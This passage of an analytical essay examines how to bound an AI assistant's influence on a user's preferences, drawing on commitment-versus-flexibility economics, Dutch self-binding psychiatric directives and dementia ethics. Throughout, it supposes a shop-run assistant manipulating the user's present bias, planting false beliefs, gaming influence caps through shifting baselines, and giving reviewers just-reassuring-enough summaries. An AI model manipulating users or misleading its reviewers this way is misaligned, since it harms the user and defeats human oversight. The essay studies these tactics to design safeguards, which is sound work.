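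A waiting period also delays changes that should count at once. If a new test shows that Alice has a food allergy, she can immediately veto meals that contain the allergen, but she shouldn't have to wait a month to be offered suitable ones. Designers could shorten the wait when someone can check her reason for the change.

### Treatment, teaching and the choice of baseline

Every limit on the size of a preference change needs a baseline, and choosing one involves a judgment about how a person's life ought to go. Suppose a man's desire to drink would stay at 0.8 without help, and a good treatment programme would bring it down to 0.2. If the baseline is his desire without help, the programme moves him 0.6 away from it, three times the cap in Alice's example. Designers who use the same cap must stop the treatment a third of the way through.

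Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention may be suitable for limiting manipulation but fails when someone's existing course involves harm such as addiction, discrimination or violence. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. If a tutor would raise a pupil's interest in mathematics from 0.3 to 0.6, an AI allowed to differ from the tutor's result by at most 0.2 could leave it anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

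That still allows teaching, but people can disagree about which tutor to choose. A teacher at a religious school and one at a secular school would lead the same child to different views, and a child taught by either would find the other's influence excessive. The same is true of therapists. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people for the better may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, so designers of these systems can't simply avoid influencing people.

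It is often unclear what counts as inaction. If Alice asks her assistant whether burgers are bad for her, silence is also a response, and it might alarm her. Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, but admit this is somewhat arbitrary. They still find the idea of inaction useful for analysis, and advise more caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

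### Influence up to the limit

Even with a good baseline, a hard cap doesn't penalize influence that stays below it. If the assistant scores better when Alice likes burgers more, it has a reason to raise her preference from 0.3 to 0.5 and hold it there until it uses up its budget. Suppose designers review her preferences in week ten. The assistant can leave her preference at 0.3 for five weeks, then hold it at 0.5 for the next five. A shift of 0.2 over five weeks uses exactly its budget of 1, and the shift is at its largest when the designers review her preferences.

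A penalty discourages this because it deducts points for every bit of influence. If shifting Alice by $x$ gains the assistant $x$ points and the penalty deducts $5x^2$, its best shift is $x = 0.1$, half of what the cap allows. But a penalty sets no firm limit. If the gain rises to $4x$, the best shift becomes 0.4. Combining a penalty with a cap therefore makes sense, as does setting the cap below the largest change that designers would tolerate, because the recommender experiments suggest that measurement errors can favour the manipulative system.

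Small steps can still add up if designers keep moving the baseline. Suppose they re-estimate it each month from Alice's current preferences. The assistant can then move her by 0.2 every month, taking her from 0.3 to 1 in four months without exceeding the cap. If they keep the January baseline instead, they have to predict what she would have been like without the assistant, and after several years that prediction is mostly guesswork.

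Several systems can also together change a person's preferences more than any one of them is allowed to. If four apps each raise Alice's taste for fast food by 0.15, it goes from 0.3 to 0.9 while each app stays under its own cap. Each app's designers compare Alice with how she would be if only their app were missing, so the influence of the other three looks like part of her natural development. To limit the total, someone would have to set a single cap for Alice and count the changes from all the systems she uses against it.

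Tighter caps would reduce all of these problems, but they would also hold Alice closer to what she wanted before she had tried anything. How loose the caps should be depends partly on how much she has learned since January.

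## How much freedom to leave a biased but better-informed later self

Economists study a similar question about saving. A person's later self knows things the earlier self couldn't, such as whether the car has broken down, but also wants to spend more than the earlier self thinks it should. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out which options the earlier self should leave open to the later self.

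Designers of the hybrid have to make the same choice. June Alice can pick among the approved plans by vetoing repeatedly, so the designers have to decide how many approved plans to give her.

### Need and bias

Suppose Alice has one unit of money to divide between spending $c$ this month and savings $k$ for later. In January, she values a division at

$$\theta\, U(c) + W(k).$$

When the month arrives, she values it at

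$$\theta\, U(c) + \beta\, W(k), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

Here $\theta$ is her need for money now, not a cognitive state as in earlier sections. $U$ and $W$ measure how much she values spending and savings, and each extra bit of either adds less value than the one before. If $\beta$ is below 1, she is biased towards the present and gives savings only $\beta$ times the weight that January Alice gives them. In the burger example, Alice halved the value of her future health, so her $\beta$ was 0.5.

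The two selves agree about $\theta$, so if the car has broken down, January Alice also wants to spend more. They disagree only about how much savings matter, but only the later self knows what she needs. January Alice could write down the right amount for every case if anyone could check the later self's need without effort or expense, and she could leave every option open if $\beta$ were 1.

A later self with need $\theta$ and bias $\beta$ ranks the options exactly as an unbiased self with need $\theta/\beta$ would. So if she chooses as an unbiased self with a need of 2 would, nobody can tell from her choices whether she has that need or has a need of 1 and a bias of $\beta = 0.5$.

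### Two levels of need

Let $U$ and $W$ both be natural logarithms, and let $\theta$ be 1 in an ordinary month and 2 when the car has broken down. January Alice wants to spend $\theta/(1+\theta)$, which is 1/2 in an ordinary month and 2/3 in a bad one. Suppose she leaves her later self only these two options. The later self scores them as follows:

| Later self | Spend 1/2 | Spend 2/3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
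| β = 0.8, need 1 | −1.248 | −1.284 | 1/2 |
| β = 0.8, need 2 | −1.941 | −1.690 | 2/3 |
| β = 0.5, need 1 | −1.040 | −0.955 | 2/3 |
| β = 0.5, need 2 | −1.733 | −1.360 | 2/3 |

With the milder bias, January Alice gets exactly what she wanted. The low-need self would have liked to spend 0.56, but 1/2 suits her better than 2/3. With the stronger bias she takes 2/3 even when the car is fine, so the menu no longer separates real need from bias. The low-need self chooses as January Alice would wish only if

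$$\beta \ge \frac{\ln(4/3)}{\ln(3/2)} \approx 0.71.$$

Amador and colleagues prove that any problem with two levels of need has a threshold like this one. When $\beta$ is somewhat below it, the earlier self should still offer two options but make both more generous. If the two needs are equally likely and $\beta = 0.6$, the best options are about 0.55 and 0.70. Each is more than January Alice wants to spend, but the later self still spends more when she needs more.

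When $\beta$ is at or below the ratio of the low need to the high need, here 0.5, even that isn't worthwhile. January Alice should offer a single amount (0.6 if the needs are equally likely), though it will be wrong in both kinds of month. At $\beta = 0.5$ her average score is then −1.683, compared with −1.707 for the original two options and −1.780 if her later self can spend whatever she likes.

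### Freedom up to a limit

When needs vary by degrees, as they usually do, no menu of options gives the earlier self exactly what she wants. She can instead use a minimum-savings rule, which lets the later self spend any amount up to a limit.

Amador and colleagues show that if there is a largest possible need, the best menu always gives everyone above some level of need the same amount. Suppose needs range from 1 to 2 and $\beta = 0.8$. A later self with a need above 1.6 then acts like an unbiased self with a need above 2, which nobody has. Her request is larger than any real need could justify, so January Alice gains nothing by letting her choose among the highest amounts. The best limit is in fact tighter than this argument alone requires. It applies from the need $\theta_p$ at which

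$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p].$$

The left side is how large the need looks when Alice first reaches the limit, and the right side is the average real need of everyone at or above that point. The limit is therefore the amount that January Alice would choose for the average person who reaches it. If every need from 1 to 2 is equally likely, the results are:

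| β | Most she may spend | Need at which the limit applies | Chance that she can choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.645 | 1.64 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.606 | 1.08 | 8% |
| 2/3 or less | 0.600 | every need | 0% |

The limit itself barely moves, but the later self's freedom shrinks quickly as her bias grows. At $\beta = 2/3$ she has none left.

Under this rule, some later selves spend too much and others too little. With $\beta = 0.8$, a later self with a need of 1.2 spends 0.6, though January Alice wanted her to spend about 0.55. One with a need of 2 can spend only 0.625, though January Alice wanted her to spend 0.667. A tighter limit would reduce the overspending but leave less for later selves who really need the money.

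This simple rule isn't always the best one. Let $F(\theta)$ be the share of needs at or below $\theta$ and $f(\theta)$ their density, which measures how common needs near $\theta$ are. The rule is optimal if and only if

$$F(\theta) + (1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

never falls as $\theta$ rises to $\theta_p$. In practice, this means that the density must not drop too steeply. When $\beta = 0.8$, a need that is 1% greater may be at most about 6% less common, and when $\beta = 0.5$, at most about 3%. Equally likely needs pass the test because their density doesn't fall at all, and for a very mild bias almost every distribution passes.

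The condition can fail if most months are ordinary and a few bring a serious emergency. The earlier self then does better by also removing some of the middle options. People who would have chosen one of those must take the nearest remaining amount below or above it. Because smaller needs are much more common, more people move down than up, which is what January Alice wants. She might similarly allow herself ordinary meals and the occasional feast, with nothing in between.

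With three levels of need, the best menu can include an option that wastes some money, because the waste deters people who don't need that option. A waiting period before a new preference counts works similarly, but only if waiting is harder for someone with a passing craving than for someone with a lasting need.

If needs have no upper bound, it can be best to set no limit. For some long-tailed distributions of needs, the real needs above any proposed limit are so large on average that refusing them does more harm than allowing the overspending. This matters for Alice because the designers may be unable to say how strong a good reason for changing her diet could be.

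### Exceeding the limit after a check

A fixed limit is too low for some real emergencies. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020), the principal, who represents the earlier self, can check what the agent knows at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The agent can choose any amount up to the limit or ask for a check, and if the check shows that the need is great enough, the agent gets the amount the need justifies.

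In the example with two needs and $\beta = 0.5$, January Alice had to set a single amount of 0.6. With a reliable check, she can allow 1/2 without questions and 2/3 if her later self shows a repair bill. A low-need self gains nothing by asking for 2/3, because the check would expose her. January Alice gets what she wants in both kinds of month and pays for a check only in high-need months. If the two needs are equally likely, the check is worthwhile if it costs less than about 2.3% of the month's money each time. It also lets her be stricter in ordinary months, since she no longer has to leave room for emergencies.

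For more expensive checks, Halac and Yared find that it may be better to verify only requests of intermediate size, so that some larger ones go through unchecked. This sounds backwards, but a very large option can deter the wrong people by itself. With $\beta = 0.5$, the low-need self prefers spending 1/2 to spending 0.81, so January Alice could offer 0.81 without a check and only the high-need self would take it. (She wouldn't want to, since 0.81 is far more than even a broken car justifies.)

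An independent review of a changed preference could work like the escape clause. June Alice could choose freely among plans close to those she approved in January, and ask for a review if she wanted the assistant to go beyond that range. Most of her requests would need no review, so the reviewer would have time to examine the rest properly.

But the reviewer would have a harder job than someone who checks a repair bill. In Halac and Yared's theory, the principal verifies information that the agent already has. The reviewer could do something close to this if June Alice says her doctor has cleared her to eat burgers, by reading the doctor's letter. But if she says she now cares less about her health, no letter can show how she came to feel that way.

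An unreliable review also changes who applies. If the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of unjustified requests and applying takes no money or effort, the low-need self should always apply, since she gets 1/2 even if the reviewer turns her down. A small fee or tedious paperwork might stop her, but the paperwork won't if her assistant fills it in.

### When an AI chooses the bias

So far we have assumed that the assistant doesn't affect Alice's $\beta$. Now suppose that a shop runs the assistant and gains when she spends more. The assistant can lower $\beta$ by telling her every evening that she deserves a treat, so designers can't assume that her bias in June will be the same as the bias they measured in January.

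The two-option menu works perfectly at $\beta = 0.72$ but fails at 0.70. Even if the designers measured $\beta$ at 0.8 and left what looked like a comfortable margin, an assistant that knows the menu has to lower Alice's $\beta$ only slightly to make her spend 2/3 every month.

A limit does much better. Suppose needs again range evenly from 1 to 2, the designers have set a limit of 0.625 for $\beta = 0.8$, and the assistant pushes $\beta$ down to 0.1. Without a limit, Alice would spend between 0.91 and 0.95. With it, she spends 0.625 whatever her need, and lowering $\beta$ further changes nothing. January Alice's average score is −1.686, compared with −1.678 when the rule works as planned. The designers get this protection without having to predict how strong the manipulation will be.

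The loss is small partly because the limit was already tight. But January Alice gave her later self freedom in order to use what the later self knows, and she loses that benefit completely once every later self spends as much as she can, whether or not the car has broken down. Designers who were certain of this behavior would fix the amount at 0.6 and score −1.683, slightly better than with the limit.

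If the designers aren't certain that manipulation will be this extreme, leaving some freedom can still be better. The limit of 0.625 beats the single amount as long as the chance of such manipulation is below about 56%. If the chance is 50%, the designers should tighten the limit to about 0.608. Amador and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the bias, in a version of their model where people can resist temptation with effort. The best rule in that version still includes a minimum level of savings.

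In the original theory, however, the bias is drawn from a fixed distribution, while a manipulative AI decides how much to manipulate after seeing the rule. Suppose Alice has a need of 1 and would spend 0.556 without manipulation. Manipulating her can raise her spending by up to 0.144 under a limit of 0.7, but by only 0.069 under a limit of 0.625. If the assistant considers manipulation worth the effort and the risk of discovery only when it raises her spending by more than 0.1, it will manipulate her under the looser limit but not under the tighter one. A tight limit is therefore more valuable here than in the original theory, because it can prevent manipulation as well as contain it. An influence budget would complement the limit by restricting how far the assistant may push $\beta$.

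A rule that sets minimum savings protects Alice only from spending too much. The theory needs no limit on saving, because present bias always pulls towards spending. But if a bank ran the assistant, it might push $\beta$ up to 2, and Alice would then spend only 1/2 when the car had broken down. The minimum-savings rule would allow this. Designers who don't know the AI's objective need limits in both directions, and probably on more than money, since the AI can look for anything they forgot to limit.

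The assistant could also mislead Alice about her need without changing her patience. If it convinces her that a minor fault in the car is dangerous, she will spend 2/3 or more in an ordinary month even if she has no present bias. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds a similar equivalence for hired experts who want their advice to match the facts. In that setting, any outcome a principal can get by hiring an expert with different preferences is also available by hiring one with different beliefs. A designer who watches only for changes in what Alice values would therefore miss an easy way to change what she does, although a mechanic could check a false belief about the car.

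An adviser can also influence whether someone checks its advice. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) studies a sender who wants someone to accept a project when that person can pay for a chance to verify its quality. The sender's best disclosure takes into account both whether the person will accept and whether they will verify. An assistant might likewise give a reviewer a summary that is just reassuring enough to make a closer look seem unnecessary.

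In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2020) study tests whose inputs the tested party can falsify at a cost. If the person relying on the test can observe the falsification strategy, the best test gives them at least half the payoff they would get with full information. This is a reason to record everything the assistant sends to Alice's reviewer, including what it told Alice to say. But half is a modest guarantee, and it would be better to keep the assistant out of the review and get the doctor's letter directly from the doctor.

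### Research on biases that someone chooses

Some economists treat the bias as a choice, usually the principal's. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), the principal can use training, workplace culture or internal controls to bring an agent's objective closer to their own, but can't rewrite it completely. Alice's designers could do something similar by scheduling regular weeks without the assistant, or by giving her a friend to talk to before large decisions. A manipulative AI would push the same bias in the opposite direction, and the outcome would depend on which side could shift it more easily.

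*Optimally Biased Expertise* also has the principal pick the bias, by choosing whom to hire. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the bias vary with the circumstances, so an agent might exaggerate more when the need is greater, but the principal still knows how the bias depends on the circumstances. Amador and colleagues cite several studies of firms that design prices for customers with self-control problems. These firms have their own goals, as the shop's assistant does, but they exploit a weakness their customers already have, which is a smaller problem for the designer than creating one.

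The hybrid faces an outsider who sees the menu, chooses the later self's bias in response and then influences the check. None of these models combines all three. The calculations above suggest that a firm limit would work better against such an outsider than a finely tuned menu. An escape clause is still worth having if the reviewer can rely on evidence that the AI didn't produce. The case for wide discretion holds only where the later self knows a lot and the AI has little influence over her, so Alice might reasonably have more freedom over how to respond to an illness than over what to buy from the shop that runs her assistant.

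### Whose weight on the future is right

This theory measures all gains and losses by the earlier self's standards. Amador and colleagues assume the later self can be right about her needs but never about how much the future matters. That assumption is reasonable for someone who sincerely plans to save every month and never does. It is harder to accept if Alice has spent a year with a dying parent and concluded that she had been postponing too much of her life.

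One could describe her new attitude as a greater need for enjoyment now, which raises $\theta$ and which January Alice would want to make room for, or as a lower $\beta$, which she would want to restrict. Both descriptions predict the same choices, because only the ratio $\theta/\beta$ affects what the later self does. The designers have to decide which description applies before they can use the theory to work out how much freedom to leave, so they again have to ask January Alice which changes of mind she would accept.

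Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a parent who values schooling more than a child does, and derive conditions under which requiring a minimum amount of schooling is best. They point out that the model needs only a disagreement, whatever its source. A parent, a government or January Alice can therefore use it to decide how to exercise authority over someone who knows more than they do, but it doesn't justify their having that authority. Doctors face this problem when a patient who signed instructions for a future illness falls ill and objects to them.

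## What advance directives in medicine show about overruling a later self

During a manic episode, someone with bipolar disorder may spend their savings and refuse treatment because they feel wonderful. Many people with the disorder have been through this several times, so they have a good idea of how the next episode will go. While they are well, some write a *self-binding directive*, in which they agree to treatment they expect to refuse when they are ill. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely listen to the Sirens.

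Someone who writes a self-binding directive gives up more than Alice does under the hybrid, because they lose their veto for a while and she always keeps hers. Lawmakers have added safeguards to these directives, and designers can learn from them.

### How a self-binding directive works in Dutch law

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on these directives. It has had one since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, and new rules took effect in 2020. In the text of the law that the Dutch government published, the process goes roughly like this:

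1. A person aged 16 or over writes the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. An independent doctor or other approved expert states whether the person can reasonably judge their own interests in the matter.
2. The two of them describe the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin, the kinds of care the person accepts, how long it may last and when it should stop. They also set a date on which the directive expires.
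3. The person, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign the directive, and the public prosecutor gets a copy.
4. If the circumstances seem to have arisen, a clinician can ask the prosecutor to prepare a case. A psychiatrist who hasn't treated the person for at least a year examines them.
5. If the prosecutor thinks the case meets the legal criteria, a judge hears the person and decides within three working days. Without a directive, the judge would have three weeks.
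6. The judge can authorise compulsory care for up to six months at first, and the medical director can end it sooner.

The person can change or cancel the directive only by repeating the steps they took to write it, including getting an independent statement about their capacity. They can therefore withdraw it when they are well, but can't simply discard it during a manic episode.

Besides considering the directive, the judge must find a mental disorder, a risk of harm that results from it, and no milder way to prevent that harm (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). Clinicians must respect a competent patient's objections unless the patient is in life-threatening danger or poses a serious risk to others. So a directive mainly overrides the refusals of people who have lost the capacity to decide.

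Under Dutch law, patients can bind themselves in advance to accept psychiatric treatment more easily than they can rule it out. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors can treat someone against an advance refusal if the person meets the criteria for involuntary care.

Directives are largely meant to allow early intervention. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), people often do social and financial damage before they reach the high threshold for compulsory treatment, and regret it later. In a directive, a person can name earlier and more personal signs, such as changes in behaviour that a partner would notice. One psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues about a patient who had chosen triggers that he would meet before the usual threshold. But the law still requires the judge to find a risk of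 serious harm, so how early a directive takes effect probably depends on whether the judge counts mounting debts as serious harm.

The procedure can also use up the time that early triggers save. The prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide, and the judge then has three working days. The person can spend a lot of money while waiting for a decision. In an emergency, a mayor can authorise up to three days of compulsory care. Van Melle and colleagues report that few people complete a directive and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

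Researchers interviewed seven patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most valued the directives because they gave patients more say in their care. One psychologist described a patient whose stay could double in length if her medication started late. The policy expert said simply having a directive reassured some people enough to continue treatment voluntarily. But the interviewees also said it was hard to decide when a directive's trigger had been met, staff couldn't always find the directive in a crisis, and people seldom updated it. The interviewees had chosen to use directives, so patients in general may be less enthusiastic.

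### What people with bipolar disorder think

A larger study asked people who mostly had no access to such a law. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. Only 5.6% responded, including carers, and the analysis covers 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

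The survey asked whether it was a good idea to respect people's advance plans even if they no longer agreed with them during an episode. Of the 932 people, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) said no. Among the 565 who gave clear reasons, 463 (82%) were in favour. The 77% figure is the better guide, because people who were neutral were much less likely to explain their answer.

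Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) said illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite switch, after which they felt like a different person or mistook suicidal thoughts for their true wishes. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. Most seemed to assume that clinicians would override them only once they had lost the capacity to decide, not merely because their choices had become risky.

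Of the 65 opponents, 33 worried about practical matters, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six thought their beliefs when ill are still valid, and 26 thought overruling them would disrespect them or violate their rights. One person said that mania made them happy and productive and that they did far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to push them to accept treatment for both.

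The support is impressive because many of these people were speaking from experience. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained. But they were mostly white British, female and well educated, and the question began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea. It also didn't mention forced treatment, so some who said yes may have been thinking of a plan to stay at home.

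Alice has no comparable experience, because she has never been manipulated by an assistant, recovered and then decided how she would want others to handle it next time. Only four respondents worried about undue influence from relatives, clinicians or others, but that would be Alice's main concern.

Evidence about outcomes is encouraging, but it isn't limited to directives that bind the patient. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, cite systematic reviews that found up to 25% fewer detentions when people recorded their treatment preferences in advance. A 2025 article, *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record*, also links these documents to fewer involuntary admissions and better cooperation with clinicians. Most such documents inform clinicians without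 binding the patient, so the benefit may come from planning care together. It doesn't show that overruling people helps them.

### Whose interests count in dementia

People usually recover from a manic episode and can then say whether the treatment was right. Someone with advanced dementia won't recover, so nobody can ask them afterwards.

The best-known example is Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious disease she might develop. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, doctors would then have to choose between following the document and treating her because she now seemed content.

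Dworkin thought the document should be followed. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or the warmth of a heater, from critical interests, such as the plans and commitments that shape a whole life. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, he argued that Margo still has critical interests even though she can no longer see her life as a whole, and that the only good guide to them is what she thought when she could. In his view, critical interests matter more to how well her life goes, so following the document is better for her as well as respecting her autonomy.

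The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that doctors should assess the interests a patient with severe dementia has now, because following her old instructions could seriously harm her. Dignity and privacy matter a great deal to most competent people, but Dresser argued that they may have no effect on such a patient's well-being. *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity* summarises her more radical argument that, if a person's identity depends on their psychology, severe dementia may leave a different person, and someone else's instructions shouldn't bind her.

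The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that people with dementia can still value things, and not only feel pleasure and pain, because they may forget a great deal and still judge what is best for them. Jongsma and colleagues disagree. They think that values have to develop over time and that people with dementia probably have only passing wishes. *The problem of value change* calls that conclusion premature because it depends on a demanding definition of valuing.

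Dworkin's argument seems to give January Alice some authority over June Alice, but much less than it gives Margo's earlier self over the later Margo. The argument relies on the later person having lost her sense of her life as a whole, and June Alice can still explain how relaxed meals with friends fit into the life she wants.

Dresser's concern for present interests is a good reason to keep June Alice's veto, but her argument about identity would be dangerous here. If a large enough psychological change ended the earlier self's authority, an assistant could escape January Alice's limits by changing her more thoroughly. Jaworska's test doesn't prevent this, since June Alice clearly still values things. All three were writing about a disease, which isn't designed to win the patient's approval, as an assistant could be.

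### A directive and a patient who drew back

Dutch courts faced such a conflict after a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease in 2016. According to *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, the woman's mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home, and the woman was determined to avoid the same end.

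*Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) compares two versions of a patient's euthanasia directive. In the first, she asked for euthanasia to take place when she was still somewhat competent but could no longer live at home with her husband. In the second, she asked for it "when I consider the time right". At home she often said that she wanted to die, but not yet. In the nursing home, the geriatrician asked her about this several times, and she replied that things weren't bad enough yet.

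The woman's husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors, then put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman moved back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. She woke and tried to sit up as the lethal drug was going in, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest.

Five bodies ruled on what the geriatrician had done:

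| Body | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | She broke the rules | The versions of the directive conflicted, and she should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | The directive was ambiguous, and she should have tried to discuss her plan with the patient |
| Central disciplinary board | Warning | It agreed, but gave her credit for her careful preparation |
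| District court | Acquittal | Requiring the patient to confirm her request would make a directive pointless |
| Supreme Court | Acquittal upheld, warning set aside | Doctors may interpret a directive in the light of the circumstances |

The Dutch Supreme Court's summary of its judgment (2020) sets out when a doctor may follow an advance directive requesting euthanasia. The patient must have specifically requested euthanasia for a time when advanced dementia had left her unable to express her will. She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent colleagues. The doctor may also sedate her beforehand in case she behaves unpredictably.

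Her later words and behaviour can still prevent euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she described. But according to Buijsen's account of the ruling, once she can no longer form a will on the matter, a contrary statement doesn't automatically withdraw the request. Her resistance is therefore evidence about whether the directive applies rather than a veto.

The hybrid would have led to the opposite decision. It would have treated the woman's directive as the evaluator's approval and her drawing back as a veto, so the procedure would have stopped whether she meant to refuse or was only startled by the needle. Stopping seems right when the act is irreversible, even though it might leave someone in the condition she had most wanted to avoid.

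Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court failed to justify its ruling, because it relied on old parliamentary papers and never mentioned fundamental rights. He also reports that the geriatrician said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no. Such confidence is more dangerous when the person who carries out a directive also interprets it. An assistant that could interpret Alice's January answers "in the light of the circumstances" might conclude that they permit almost anything.

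In practice, Dutch doctors seldom rely on the earlier self alone. Between 2012 and 2019, doctors reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia, and only 14 rested on a written directive. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examined 14 directive-based cases and found that decisions took account of the patient's past wishes, present expressions and visible suffering, and that agreement among those involved was important. This is closer to requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self than the Supreme Court's ruling might suggest.

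### Which safeguards would suit Alice

A self-binding directive has to describe particular circumstances, because "treat me when I'm not myself" would leave too much to the reader's judgment. Alice could be equally specific by asking for a review if her assistant brought up her diet unprompted more than five times in a month, or if she suddenly wanted to remove one of her January limits. Message logs would show how often the assistant brought up her diet, and a friend might notice her sudden wish to remove a limit.

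The reviewer should be independent of the assistant's developer, much as the Dutch psychiatrist mustn't have treated the patient recently. Splitting the work also helps, because one mistaken or biased person can then do less harm. In the Netherlands, one person examines the patient, another brings the case and a third decides.

Time limits are harder to copy because a psychiatric patient will probably recover before the authorisation runs out, whereas an assistant's influence may last for years. If Alice's January limits expired after twelve months, the assistant could keep reassuring her until then, but permanent limits would bind her indefinitely. One solution is to let the limits expire unless an independent reviewer finds a specific reason to extend them. The assistant would avoid the subject beforehand, as it would during a waiting period.

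Doctors also treat refusals and requests differently. *No (true) right to die* observes that people largely accept advance directives that refuse treatment, but find euthanasia based on an advance request much more controversial. A refusal requires others to leave the patient's body alone, while a request requires someone to act. The hybrid likewise makes it easier for Alice to veto a plan than to ratify a new preference.

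Self-binding directives are an exception because they are meant to override a later refusal. January Alice might want one, for example, to stop her later self from cancelling treatment for an eating disorder. But each exception would give the assistant a plan that Alice couldn't block, and a reason to persuade her to sign more directives. If designers allow exceptions at all, they should probably require a human clinician and a court, and keep the assistant out of the drafting and the decision.

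### When the later self is competent

Capacity tests assess how someone makes a decision. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. An unwise choice alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity.

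June Alice would pass easily. She knows what burgers may do to her blood pressure, can remember and discuss it, and has decided she would rather enjoy her food. She has no illness that affects her judgment. If months of reassurance counted as a "disturbance" of her mind, so would advertising or falling in love.

A diagnosis also gives clinicians evidence that is separate from the decision they might overrule. A manic patient may have hardly slept for days, and may have behaved the same way before the last three admissions. With Alice, the new request may be the only sign that something is wrong. A reviewer who treats her wish for a burger as proof that the assistant manipulated her is reasoning in a circle, and nothing she says could show that the wish is her own.

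Even in medicine, overruling people because they have lost capacity is controversial. Gergel and colleagues note that the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to both capacity assessment and involuntary treatment. Their survey gives good grounds for overruling people who *want* this when they are ill, but not for overruling people who don't. Many more people will object to losing authority because of a conversation with a chatbot than because of a serious illness.

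### Whether a finding of manipulation could take its place

Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts can already set aside a competent adult's gift or contract because of how someone obtained it, even if the adult fully understood it. In English law, if the adult trusted the other party and the transaction calls for an explanation, the other party generally has to show that the adult decided freely. It would make sense to place a similar burden on the developer in Alice's case, since the developer holds logs that she doesn't have.

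But a judge who cancels a gift rules only on that transaction. The judge doesn't declare the giver's affection for the recipient worthless, and the giver can still act on it again after taking independent advice. A finding about June Alice should likewise discount only the particular change that the assistant caused, not everything she now thinks about food.

A doctor assessing capacity can test what a patient is able to do today, but the reviewer would have to work out what the assistant did over several months and whether Alice had approved that kind of influence. The reviewer can establish most of this from the logs but, as with any baseline, nobody can observe whether she would have changed her mind without that influence.

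No single profession is well placed to do this. An engineer could find a pattern in the messages without knowing whether it mattered to Alice, and a psychologist could talk to her and miss the pattern. A small independent panel with access to the logs and testimony from someone who knows Alice seems most sensible. It would be far too expensive to use for every change of mind, so it would have to be reserved for large or lasting ones.

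Even a good panel could often be wrong. Suppose it detects 80% of manipulated changes and wrongly condemns 10% of honest ones. If 5% of the changes it sees are the result of manipulation, only

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 30\%$$

of its findings of manipulation are correct. If half of the changes are manipulated, the figure rises to 89%. Specific triggers therefore do more than save money, because they raise the share of suspicious cases among those that reach the panel.

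The risk of error is also a reason to keep the consequences of a finding mild. In psychiatry, a finding of incapacity can lead to forced treatment. In the hybrid, a finding of manipulation would only stop Alice from ratifying the new preference temporarily. She could still veto every plan and buy a burger herself.

June Alice can also read the finding and think about it, which a patient in a severe manic episode often can't do. She may be horrified by the logs and go back to her old view. Or she may agree that the assistant manipulated her, spend three months without it, talk to her doctor and conclude that she *had* worried too much. January Alice gave reassurance from the assistant a weight of 0, so under her rule the evaluator must still ignore the new preference. But by then that preference rests on more than the assistant's messages, and the panel would have a good case for letting her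 ratify it.
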